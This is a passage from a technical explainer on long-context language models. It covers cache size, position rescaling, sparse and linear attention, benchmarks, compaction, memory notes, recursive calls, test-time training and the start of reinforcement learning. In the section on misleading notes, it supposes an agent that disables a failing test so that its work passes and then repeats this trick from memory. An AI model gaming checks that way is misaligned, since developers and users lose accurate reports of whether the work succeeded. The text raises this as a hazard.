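where the first 2 stands for keys and values. A million tokens take 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the model's own parameters occupy. The hardware has to read this cache again for every new token, and each user with a different text needs a separate one.

In the example, 64 query heads already share 8 sets of keys and values, so the cache is one eighth the size it would be if each query head had its own set. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced, goes further by storing a single shorter vector per token, from which the layer reconstructs the keys and values. In the open model Ring-2.5-1T, MLA makes the cache about 4.5 times smaller than sharing heads does, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). Both methods reduce the cache by a constant factor, so it still grows in proportion to the length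 of the text.

Some companies have passed the cost on to users. In March 2026, according to Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000. Anthropic dropped its surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 that month, so prices don't closely track the cost of computing attention.

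### Rescaling positions

The attention formula does not depend on a token's position in the text, so the network needs a separate way to represent order. A common method, rotary position encoding (RoPE), divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the network compares a query with a key, the result then depends on the distance between the two tokens. With 128 dimensions and the original settings, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 0.000115 radians, so the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn.

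This causes trouble when a text is longer than any in training. In a model trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair never turned more than 54 degrees. At 32,768 tokens it turns 217 degrees, an angle the model has not learned to handle. Dividing all positions by four brings the angles back into the training range, but it also leaves neighbouring tokens only a quarter of a radian apart in the fastest pair, which makes word order harder to distinguish. Methods such as YaRN therefore rescale the slow pairs and leave the fast ones almost unchanged.

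Developers then add long documents late in pretraining so that the model can adapt to the new positions. Training on long texts throughout would take far more compute, because the computation in attention grows quadratically with length. A model learns little about distant connections from a long document made of unrelated articles, because the earlier articles don't help it predict the later ones.

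Rescaling without further training achieves little. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares several adjustments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On QA-1, a question-answering task, the unmodified model's accuracy fell from 86.4% at 4K tokens to 71.4% at 64K. Self-Extend, which gives distant tokens coarser positions and leaves nearby ones exact, scored the same at 4K and 73.2% at 64K. Ms-PoE, which uses a different scaling factor in each attention head, did worse than the unmodified model at both lengths, scoring 83.0% at 4K and 71.0% at 64K.

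### Attending to selected tokens

Rescaling lets a model read distant tokens, but it doesn't reduce the compute and memory that attention needs. The simplest way to reduce them is to let each token attend only to a sliding window of the most recent tokens. According to *HySparse* (2026), models such as GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash alternate between sliding-window layers and full-attention layers, and the window can be as small as 128 tokens. A layer with a 128-token window needs a cache for only 128 tokens, however long the text is. But it can't attend to anything outside that window, so the model depends on its few full-attention layers for all distant information.

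*Prefill-as-a-Service* measures how fast models generate cache data while they read a prompt of 32K tokens. MiMo-V2-Flash produced 4.66 gigabits a second, while MiniMax-M2.5, a model of similar size with full attention in every layer, produced 59.93. This thirteenfold difference depends on how quickly each model reads as well as on cache size. It shows how much less data MiMo-V2-Flash has to move between machines when one machine reads the prompt and another writes the answer.

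A fixed window discards old tokens even if they are relevant, whereas DeepSeek's sparse attention selects tokens by content. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one. The layer then applies ordinary attention only to the highest-scoring tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) gives the number selected as 2,048. In a text of 131,072 tokens, the main attention calculation for the last token is therefore 64 times smaller.

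To teach the indexer what to select, DeepSeek started from a finished model with full attention and first trained only the indexer to imitate the distribution of the model's attention weights. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model to work with 2,048 selected tokens at a time. A developer can use this procedure to add sparse attention to an existing model without repeating pretraining.

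The indexer also limits the savings, because it still scores every earlier token and its compute grows with the square of the length. *IndexCache* describes it as needing about an order of magnitude less compute than the main attention. If one indexer comparison takes a tenth of the compute of a full one, the last of 131,072 tokens requires the equivalent of 13,107 + 2,048 = 15,155 full comparisons. The total saving is then 8.6-fold rather than 64-fold, and it cannot exceed tenfold at any length. *IndexCache* reduces the indexer's compute by letting some layers reuse another layer's selection. Memory also remains a problem, because any token might be relevant to a later one and the cache therefore has to keep them all.

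### Layers with a fixed-size state

Linear attention removes the growing cache altogether. Instead of storing every key and value, a layer adds them to a matrix S of fixed size. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes a version with a constant rate of decay, which amounts to

Sₜ = λSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

where λ is slightly below 1, so that old entries fade. To look something up, the layer multiplies the matrix by the current query. Each token takes the same amount of work, whether it is the hundredth or the millionth.

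A matrix of fixed size can hold only so much, however. Keys with 128 dimensions can point in at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so one such matrix can return at most 128 stored values without mixing them up. More elaborate versions use the space better. Kimi Delta Attention, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed for its model Kimi Linear, first checks which value the matrix currently returns for a key and then corrects it:

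Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

This rule leaves out the decay, and β determines how strongly the new value replaces the old one. If a text says that a meeting is on Monday and later moves it to Thursday, the rule can replace Monday with Thursday, whereas simple addition would leave a blend of both.

*KVBuffer* (2026) reports that simple linear attention makes models worse at finding information in long texts and worse overall. Later versions are more practical, but many developers still mix in some layers with full attention, which are good at retrieval. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Kimi Linear has three linear layers for every full-attention layer, the ratio its developers found to be the best compromise between efficiency and accuracy. At that ratio, the mixture did better on average than full attention in their tests,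 although a better average does not rule out weaker recall of single details.

*Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) gives the dimensions of Qwen3.5-4B, which uses the same three-to-one ratio. Its 8 full-attention layers add 2 × 8 × 4 × 256 = 16,384 numbers to the cache for every token, while the matrices of its 24 linear layers always hold about 12.6 million numbers. The cache and the matrices are the same size at 768 tokens. At a million tokens and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 33 GB and the matrices take 25 MB. The cache would be four times larger, at 131 GB, if all 32 layers used full attention, but it grows with the text in both designs.

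The effect on speed can be larger. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that at a context of a million tokens, Kimi Linear takes 1.84 milliseconds to generate a token, compared with 11.48 for a model with full attention and MLA. The paper also reports that Kimi Linear reduces the cache by 75% to 90%. The three-to-one ratio alone would reduce it by 75%.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that Kimi K3 needs about 24 GiB of cache for a million tokens, while a conventional model of the same depth and width would need 2.5 TiB, or 107 times as much. In Kimi K3, 69 of 93 layers use linear attention, so leaving them out of the cache saves a factor of 93 / 24 ≈ 3.9. The remaining factor of about 28 comes from compressing the keys and values in the other 24 layers. This second factor depends on an assumed vector length of 512, because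 Moonshot AI has not published the actual length.

### Advertised and usable length

These methods make it practical for a model to accept a million tokens, but an advertised window is only the number of tokens the model accepts. The usable length is the longest input on which the model still does a given task well, so it varies by task. In the oldest kind of test, the model must find one sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack). Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) found that developers had used different versions of this test on different models, so their published results were not comparable.

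The planted sentence usually shares words with the question, which makes the test easy. NoLiMa, short for No Literal Matching, removes this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the opera house with Dresden to find the relevant sentence.

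Longer text lowers scores much more on NoLiMa. In the comparison of position adjustments, Qwen2.5-7B kept 89% of its QA-1 score when the text grew from 4K to 32K tokens, but only 47% of its NoLiMa score, which fell from 36.7% to 17.2%. Qwen3-4B's NoLiMa score fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The best adjustment, which changes the position encoding according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score to 56.5% at 4K and 29.1% at 32K. The adjustment improved the score at both lengths, but the score still roughly halved as the text grew, so the model was not much less sensitive to length. Both models are small, and frontier models may lose far less.

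One likely reason for the decline is that attention weights have to add up to 1. Suppose the relevant token scores 5 points higher than every other token, which multiplies its weight by e⁵ ≈ 148. It then receives 13% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.15% among 100,000. A model can compensate by making its scores more extreme, but only if it can tell the relevant token from all the others, which is harder without shared words.

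By the same reasoning, text that resembles the answer should do more harm than unrelated text. *UNREAL* (2026) tested this on NoLiMa by always including the passage with the answer and varying the text around it. Passages that a search system had picked as relevant to the question lowered the score more than the same number of random passages, and the gap widened with more passages. Performance therefore depends on more than the number of tokens, though length by itself also seems to lower it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models do worse on longer inputs even when they find the right information.

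The best-known study of the problem is Chroma's *Context Rot* (Hong et al., 2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. According to ZenML's summary, the experiments varied how closely the needle resembled the question, whether there were distracting passages, and how the surrounding text was structured. The models became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying text. They all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results don't describe current models.

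The progress since then is clearest on MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and must reproduce a particular answer, such as the third. In the version with eight identical requests, a model that found all the answers and picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on conversations of 512K to 1M tokens. All three models had an advertised context window of a million tokens.

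By September 2026, OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in the same range of lengths, and 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models had scored about a third six months earlier, and the improvement did not require a larger window. Astra scored 100% at 256K to 512K tokens, so the test can no longer measure improvement at those lengths.

Near-perfect retrieval doesn't mean that a model can reason equally well over the whole window. GraphWalks tests this by filling the context with a list of connections between nodes that have meaningless names. In the "parents" task, the model lists all nodes with a connection leading to a given node. In breadth-first search, it lists the nodes exactly N steps away, so it has to find the first set of nodes, look up the connections of each one, and continue from there. The score is F1, which penalises both missing and wrong nodes. Anthropic published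 these results in June 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5:

| Model | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M | Breadth-first, 256K | Breadth-first, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

Mythos 5 lost 2.5 points on the parents task when the graph grew, but almost 12 on breadth-first search. In breadth-first search, an error in an early step carries over to every later one, so a small drop in the reliability of each lookup can produce a large drop in the accuracy of the final answer. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less exact than the one among the Claude models, because Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI and used a corrected prompt and scoring rule for its own models. The problems in the 1M set exceed the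 limit of Anthropic's public service, so customers can't reproduce those results.

### What a longer window adds

The tests above vary the length of the problem, so they measure how well a model performs when its window is full, but not how much more context helps. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same tasks with different amounts of context.

*UNREAL* comes close to this on LOFT, a benchmark of questions about large collections of documents. It compares giving a model the full context with giving it a limited number of selected passages, and every limit it tried produced better answers than the full context. *UNREAL* also tests a method that selects passages without a separate search engine. The method averages the model's own attention keys over each passage, compares them with the averaged queries of the question, and ranks the passages by the result. It is much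 like DeepSeek's indexer, except that it selects once for the whole question rather than for every token and layer.

Giving a model less text is also much cheaper. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so filling its million-token window costs $8, while a selection of 10,000 tokens costs 8 cents. A 98% discount on cached input narrows the gap when many questions concern the same text, but not when each question needs different text.

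LOFT favours selection, though, because a few passages usually contain the whole answer. Agents produce a different kind of long context, made up of their own searches, commands and results, and the evidence on these is mixed. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic allowed it up to 10 million tokens in total, but the harness summarised the older context whenever it reached 200,000, a fifth of the available window. On DRACO, a set of research questions, Anthropic let the context grow to 980,000 tokens and reported that summarising didn't significantly help. Cost may have influenced the decision to summarise on BrowseComp, and neither test isolates the effect of the window. Together, they suggest that an agent can do well on some long tasks with much less than a million tokens in context.

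Programming may depend more on the window. In September 2026, Anthropic used ProgramBench as the long-context test for Claude Fable 5.1. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write source code that reproduces the program's behavior. Some attempts filled the million-token window. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Opus 5. All three models could use a large window, so these scores don't show how much it contributed. Capping Fable 5.1 at 200,000 tokens on the same 166 tasks would give a much better idea of the window's effect.

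A longer window clearly helps when the input can't be divided and the model can't know in advance which parts it will need. In breadth-first search, for example, each step determines what to look up next, so selecting parts of the graph once, based on the question, would miss most of the later nodes. The window matters less if an agent has tools and the graph's connections are in a file, because the agent could write a short program to search them without reading the graph itself. That doesn't work for a novel or a set of contracts, where the connections are in the meaning of the text and a program can't simply follow them. A longer window also leaves room for longer rollouts in training.

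## Memory that outlasts the context window

An agent that works on a program for several days can produce more text than a million-token window holds, and a new session normally starts without any of it. In this section, memory means information that a model can still use after the original text has left the window, and it can be kept in four places.

| Where the information is | What the system writes, and when | How the model reads it back | How it goes wrong |
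|---|---|---|---|
| In a summary (compaction) | A summary of old context, as the window fills up | The summary stays in the window | Details missing from the summary are lost |
| In external notes | Facts, lessons or past attempts, during or after a task | A search or a file read copies them into the window | The model retrieves the wrong note, or trusts a bad one |
| In the original input, outside the model | The whole input, at the start | The model searches it with code and calls itself on parts of it | Faulty code, or far too many calls |
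| In the weights | Changed parameters, during reading or after feedback | Every later prediction uses them | New learning damages old knowledge |

In experiments, adding memory to a fixed model often improves its performance on long tasks. The size of the gain depends heavily on what the system stores, and some kinds of stored notes make agents perform worse.

### Compaction

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) describes a typical procedure. In one set-up, the agent has a window of 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 remain, the harness prompts the model to summarise the goal, the actions so far, important observations, unresolved errors and plausible next steps. The agent then continues in a new context that contains the summary and an exact copy of the last two steps. The harness allows three compactions, so one task can use up to four windows.

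Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, is the dominant approach for agents on long tasks, according to *Slipstream* (2026). Many harnesses trigger it well before the window is full because models do worse on long inputs. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both rely on these summaries.

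Li and colleagues ran the same models with and without compaction on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and all of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The versions marked RL were trained without compaction. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | SWE-bench, off | SWE-bench, on | Terminal-Bench, off | Terminal-Bench, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 47.3 | 50.5 | 14.6 | 13.5 |
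| GLM-4.7-Flash, RL | 52.5 | 48.2 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.8 | 59.8 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, RL | 58.3 | 62.5 | 20.2 | 23.6 |

Compaction helped the larger model on both tests and hurt the smaller one after RL, but several of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Compaction also lets an agent use up to four times as many tokens, so part of any gain may come from the extra tokens rather than the summary. In a more informative comparison with a longer window, GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.8% of the SWE-bench tasks with compaction in an 80,000-token window and 59.5% without compaction in a 160,000-token window. On these tasks, summaries seem to have replaced the longer window without a measurable loss.

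The quality of the summary matters more than having one at all. As the agent, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 49.0% on SWE-bench when Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote the summaries, 50.5% when it wrote its own, and 55.5% when Qwen3.5-27B wrote them. This 6.5-point range is about twice the gain from switching compaction on. The range may overstate the value of good memory, though, because the summaries include plausible next steps, so a stronger summariser can pass on a better plan as well as a better record. Models can also learn to write better summaries through RL, and the training of the open model GLM-5.2 included Li and colleagues' method.

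Long tasks need several compactions, and each new summary covers the previous summary as well as the latest steps. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 73% chance of surviving three. The harm may only appear much later, when the agent needs a file path that an early summary left out. As *RECAP* (2026) explains, this delay makes it hard to trace a failed task back to the summary that caused the failure. An agent can sometimes recover the detail by repeating its earlier work, but this uses extra tokens and time.

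A harness can also delete selected parts of the context instead of summarising everything. Old tool results are good candidates, because the agent can usually read a file or run a search again. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that this deletion improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29%, and by 39% when combined with a notes tool. The notes therefore added about 8% over deletion alone (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). In a web search test of 100 turns, deletion cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exhausted the window. The baseline in such cases is weak, because an agent without deletion stops partway through the task.

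### Notes and retrieval

Summaries normally last only as long as the task, so a system has to store information outside the context to carry it into a new session. Anthropic's notes tool gives the model a directory of files that remain after the conversation ends. The model can create, read, update and delete these files, and it decides what to write and which file to open.

Other systems make those decisions automatically. Products such as Mem0 and Zep extract facts from a conversation or build a graph of them before anyone has asked a question, so they must predict which facts will matter. When a question arrives, a search selects a few entries and puts them in the window. The search may match words or compare embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a passage.

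*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) compares several kinds of memory in agents that use tools. An episode cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 when a language model extracted facts to store, and $0.00126 when the agent reread its full history. Extraction cost about half as much as rereading, but it lowered accuracy by up to 60 points in one of the test domains. All the options cost a fraction of a cent, so reliability mattered much more than price.

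Memory helps most when later work depends on earlier sessions. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark of such work, agents that actively managed a memory completed over 80% of tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that relied on long context alone. The survey concludes that having memory often matters more than the choice of model. That seems too general, since MemoryArena's tasks were designed to need memory.

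The difference in token use is larger in Slay the Spire 2, a card video game in which one run involves hundreds of decisions. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports on AgenticSTS, an agent that stores structured notes instead of a growing transcript. It won 6 of 10 games, while two public agents with growing transcripts won none of their 5 games each and used 66 to 90 times as many tokens per point scored. All three used Gemini 3.1 Pro for strategic decisions. If the agents had been equally likely to win each game, AgenticSTS would have taken all six wins only about 0.5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the three harnesses differ in more than memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate memory's effect.

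Stronger models may need less help from memory systems. *MemoryTax* (2026) compares Mem0, Zep, word search and full context with three coding agents that search the raw history using their own tools. Each method ran with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 on one long conversation from the LoCoMo benchmark. With Opus 5.5, a coding agent called Pi offered the best combination of cost and accuracy. The paper calls agent memory "a costly patch for a weak model", because a memory system can be no better than the model that writes its entries. One conversation is thin evidence for that conclusion, and all but one answer of Pi's lead came from photo captions that only the coding agents could read.

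### When notes mislead

Notes can do harm if they record a mistake. Suppose an agent responds to a bug by disabling the test that revealed it, and the harness stores the attempt as a success. When a similar bug appears, the agent retrieves the attempt and may do the same again. An agent can also draw the wrong general lesson from a good attempt. If a method succeeds on three tasks that all involve small files, the agent might note that the method works, without noticing that it fails on large ones.

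*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) tested different kinds of stored experience on new tasks, in nine combinations of benchmark and model. Agents with records of past attempts succeeded on 53.5% of tasks on average, but adding general lessons to those records lowered the average to 49.3%. Agents with only the lessons succeeded on 49.0%. The best of the four methods stored past attempts and wrote any guidance afresh for each task. It succeeded on 59.9% of tasks and used the fewest model calls on average. This probably worked better because an agent that writes guidance with the new task in view can leave out whatever doesn't apply.

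A system's accuracy and token use also depend on when it checks its notes. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) compares methods for removing misleading coincidences from memory. Methods that rewrite or reconsider notes after each retrieval need extra model calls for every question. A method that checks each note once, when storing it, and then reorders the search results with little computation was more accurate and used far fewer tokens.

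A true but irrelevant note can distract a model. The LessWrong post *When Memories Get Good* describes giving models such a note about apples. Claude ignored it, but Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. This is one user's experience, but it fits the Slay the Spire results, where one model's notes were of little use to others. A developer who replaces the model may therefore have to rebuild its memory too.

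### Searching the input with code

Summaries and notes discard information before it is clear what will be needed later. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) avoids this by keeping the whole input outside the model's context, as a variable in a Python session. At first, the model receives only the question, the length of the text and a short sample from its beginning. It then writes code to search the text, split it into pieces and send pieces to further model calls. The session stores the results in other variables, and only a shortened version of any printed output enters the model's context. The loop ends when the model assigns a value to a variable reserved for the final answer.

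Suppose a model is given 1,000 questions and must find every pair about the same kind of thing. There are 499,500 pairs, far too many for a model to compare one at a time. A recursive model can split the questions among ten calls, have each call label its 100 questions by type, and use ordinary code to assemble the pairs. The code can also return an answer longer than the model could write in a single output.

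In the main experiments, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the further calls. The table gives scores in percent and the average cost per task. BrowseComp-Plus requires answering questions from a set of 1,000 documents, OOLONG requires counting over almost every line of the input, and OOLONG-Pairs is a task like the one above.

| Task and input length | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | Recursive |
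|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens | 0 (input too long) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The last two inputs fit easily in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, so the method does more than make long inputs fit. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, the comparison is unfair to compaction because the researchers saved money by having the very small GPT-5-nano write the summaries. Li and colleagues' results show how much a weak summariser can hurt performance.

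The two parts of the method help with different tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, access to the text outside the window was evidently enough. GPT-5 scored 88.0% by searching with code, without any further model calls, and OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0% when it received the documents as a file. On OOLONG, which requires understanding every line, GPT-5 scored 36.0% without further calls, worse than it scored by reading the input directly.

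Recursion can also multiply mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues let the calls make their own recursive calls, GPT-5 improved from 58.0% to 65.5% on OOLONG-Pairs, but Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0% to 26.0% on OOLONG. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them. Before the researchers added a warning to its instructions, it could make thousands of calls for a basic task. Typical GPT-5 runs cost less than reading the whole input, but a few runaway runs pushed the average cost above that of reading it all.

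### Changing the weights

All of these methods store text, which the model must read again each time. A model can instead store what it reads in its own parameters, much as it does in pretraining. The simplest rule for such test-time training is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

where W stands for the weights, ℓₜ is the model's next-token loss on the token that has just arrived, and ∇ℓₜ is the direction in which a change of the weights would increase that loss fastest. The model takes a step of size η in the opposite direction. No separate look-up is necessary, because the changed weights affect every later prediction.

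In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) made this practical by averaging the update over about 1,000 tokens and changing only part of the last quarter of the network. A sliding window of 8,000 tokens handles the most recent text. To prepare the model for these updates, they applied them to each text during training, as they would in use, and adjusted the model's starting weights to minimise the loss along the way.

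At 128,000 tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters that updated its weights as it read predicted text slightly better than a similar model with full attention, and read the input 2.7 times as fast. Much of its advantage came early in the text, even before the first update, so memory doesn't explain all of it. The updates also didn't help with exact recall: the model retrieved a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention and 7% for a sliding window with no weight updates.

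Titans, a design from Google, puts the memory in a small separate network M. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, train M during use to return the value v that belongs to a key k, by reducing the error ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖². The update is

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ
Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

An unexpected token produces a larger gradient and so changes the memory more, with θ scaling the size of the change. The term S carries some of that surprise over to the following tokens, since the text after a surprising event may matter too. The forgetting rate α makes room for new information. At a constant α of 0.01, 37% of an old entry would remain after 100 tokens. The model reads the memory by passing a query through M, which leaves M unchanged.

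If M is a single matrix, removing the forgetting and the carried-over surprise turns this into the correction rule of Kimi Delta Attention, with β = 2θ. Learning during use and linear attention are therefore closely related. In both, as *ATLAS* (2025) points out, the system usually clears the memory before the next independent text, so no lasting skill carries over.

Making the memory permanent would not be enough by itself. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built a small version of Titans and found that the memory module improved its results. They then froze the rest of the network and updated only the memory on new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it then slowly declined. This may be because the frozen network kept producing the same keys and values while the memory changed. Their models were small, so larger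 ones may behave differently.

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes replacing ordinary feed-forward layers with a series of memories that work on different timescales. Fast memories would follow the current text, while slow ones would retain useful information for longer. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) imitates this with external notes, without changing any weights. It keeps past prompts and responses in two stores and moves frequent or significant entries to the longer-lasting one.

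### Why new learning overwrites old

Continual learning means updating a model on new material over time without losing what it already knows. This is difficult because facts share parameters. Suppose a memory matrix returns one number for each key, and two keys of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6. Storing 10 under the first key makes the second return 6. If the second should return 0, the correction rule subtracts 6 from it, but this also subtracts 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 from the first, which now returns 6.4 even though its correct value is still 10.

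A language model that trains on one new corpus after another can rapidly get worse on the earlier ones, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that larger models forget more.

The most direct remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples, or examples the model generates itself, into the new training data. *CLaaS* applies rehearsal to learning from feedback during deployment. Another remedy is to restrict the update. Tandon and colleagues paired each layer that changes with one that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. Low-rank adaptation freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 addition has 131,072 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Restricting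 the update this way limits the damage to earlier knowledge, but also limits how much the model can learn.

Compute is another obstacle. Updating all of a model's weights once on a long input takes as much computation as generating about 1.2 times as many tokens as the input contains, according to *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025). The paper's method updates only the part of attention that produces queries, so the model can keep its existing cache of keys and values.

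### Do deployed models need to learn?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that would take more than the next few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the exchange.

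The case for changing a model's weights starts from how people become good at a job. An experienced editor has learned to make thousands of small judgements from feedback, and could write down only some of them. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that companies were instead building separate training environments for skills such as using a browser or Excel, which would be unnecessary if models were close to learning as people do. Patel doubted that any predefined set of skills could automate even one job, because the demands of a job vary so much from place to place. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* accepts that models can't yet learn this way but argues that research on changing weights may soon make it possible.

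Others argue that a model that learns well from its context needs only the right context, not new weights. The newsletter Interconnects calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". For example, a model that could see all of a writer's published posts, with their topics and readership figures, could probably give useful advice about the next one. Text is also easier to correct than weights, since a user can open a file and delete a false note. If work generates 30,000 tokens a day, a window of 1 million tokens holds about a month of it, and a window of 15 million would hold 500 days.

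Cost weakens the long-context half of this argument. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, reading 15 million tokens would cost $120, or $2.40 with the discount for cached text. Even at the discounted price, an agent that took 1,000 steps with all of it in context would spend $2,400. To avoid that expense, the agent would have to select from its record, so it would face the same risks of omission and bad retrieval as any other system with notes.

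In 2026, the memory that developers offer with frontier agents is mostly text. Claude Code and Codex summarise their context, and Anthropic recommends compacting long conversations, deleting bulky documents from the context and using files to store knowledge needed in later sessions. None of these methods changes the model's weights. Newer models make better use of notes. In Anthropic's own test on Slay the Spire, access to memory files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's.

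So far the evidence favours the view that context and notes are enough, at least for facts and the state of a project, but it is weaker for skills. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, the least useful thing to store was written lessons, which are the closest equivalent to an editor's judgement. To test this directly, researchers could give two copies of one model the same months of work and feedback, let both keep notes but only one update its weights, and compare them on new tasks from the same job.

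## Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps

Before releasing a model, developers teach it skills by training it on thousands of tasks that a program can score and using the scores to adjust its weights. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers trained the first reasoning models mainly on mathematics and programming problems, which the models answered in a single response. They also train agents on tasks such as repairing a large program, where one attempt, called a rollout, can include hundreds of commands and is scored only at the end.

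Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps makes a model much more reliable at things it could already do some of the time. It can also teach the model to solve problems it almost never solved before, but mainly when the model learned the parts of the solution in pretraining and the training tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. The model learns whatever earns a high score, which isn't always what the developer wanted.

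### One training cycle

A task for a coding agent might consist of a software project with a bug, a short request to fix it, and tests that fail until the bug is gone. The training system copies the project into eight sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines, and the model makes one attempt in each. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. In each sandbox, the model reads and edits files and runs commands until it stops. The verifier then runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

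Next, the training procedure has to decide how strongly to reinforce each rollout. In a common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), this depends on how the rollout compares with the others on the same task. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

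The last step adjusts the weights to increase ρ × A for every token the model wrote, where A is the token's advantage and ρ is its probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version in which changes in ρ beyond a set limit don't count, so that one group of rollouts can't alter the model too much. The updated model then attempts the next tasks.

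### Tasks at the edge of a model's ability

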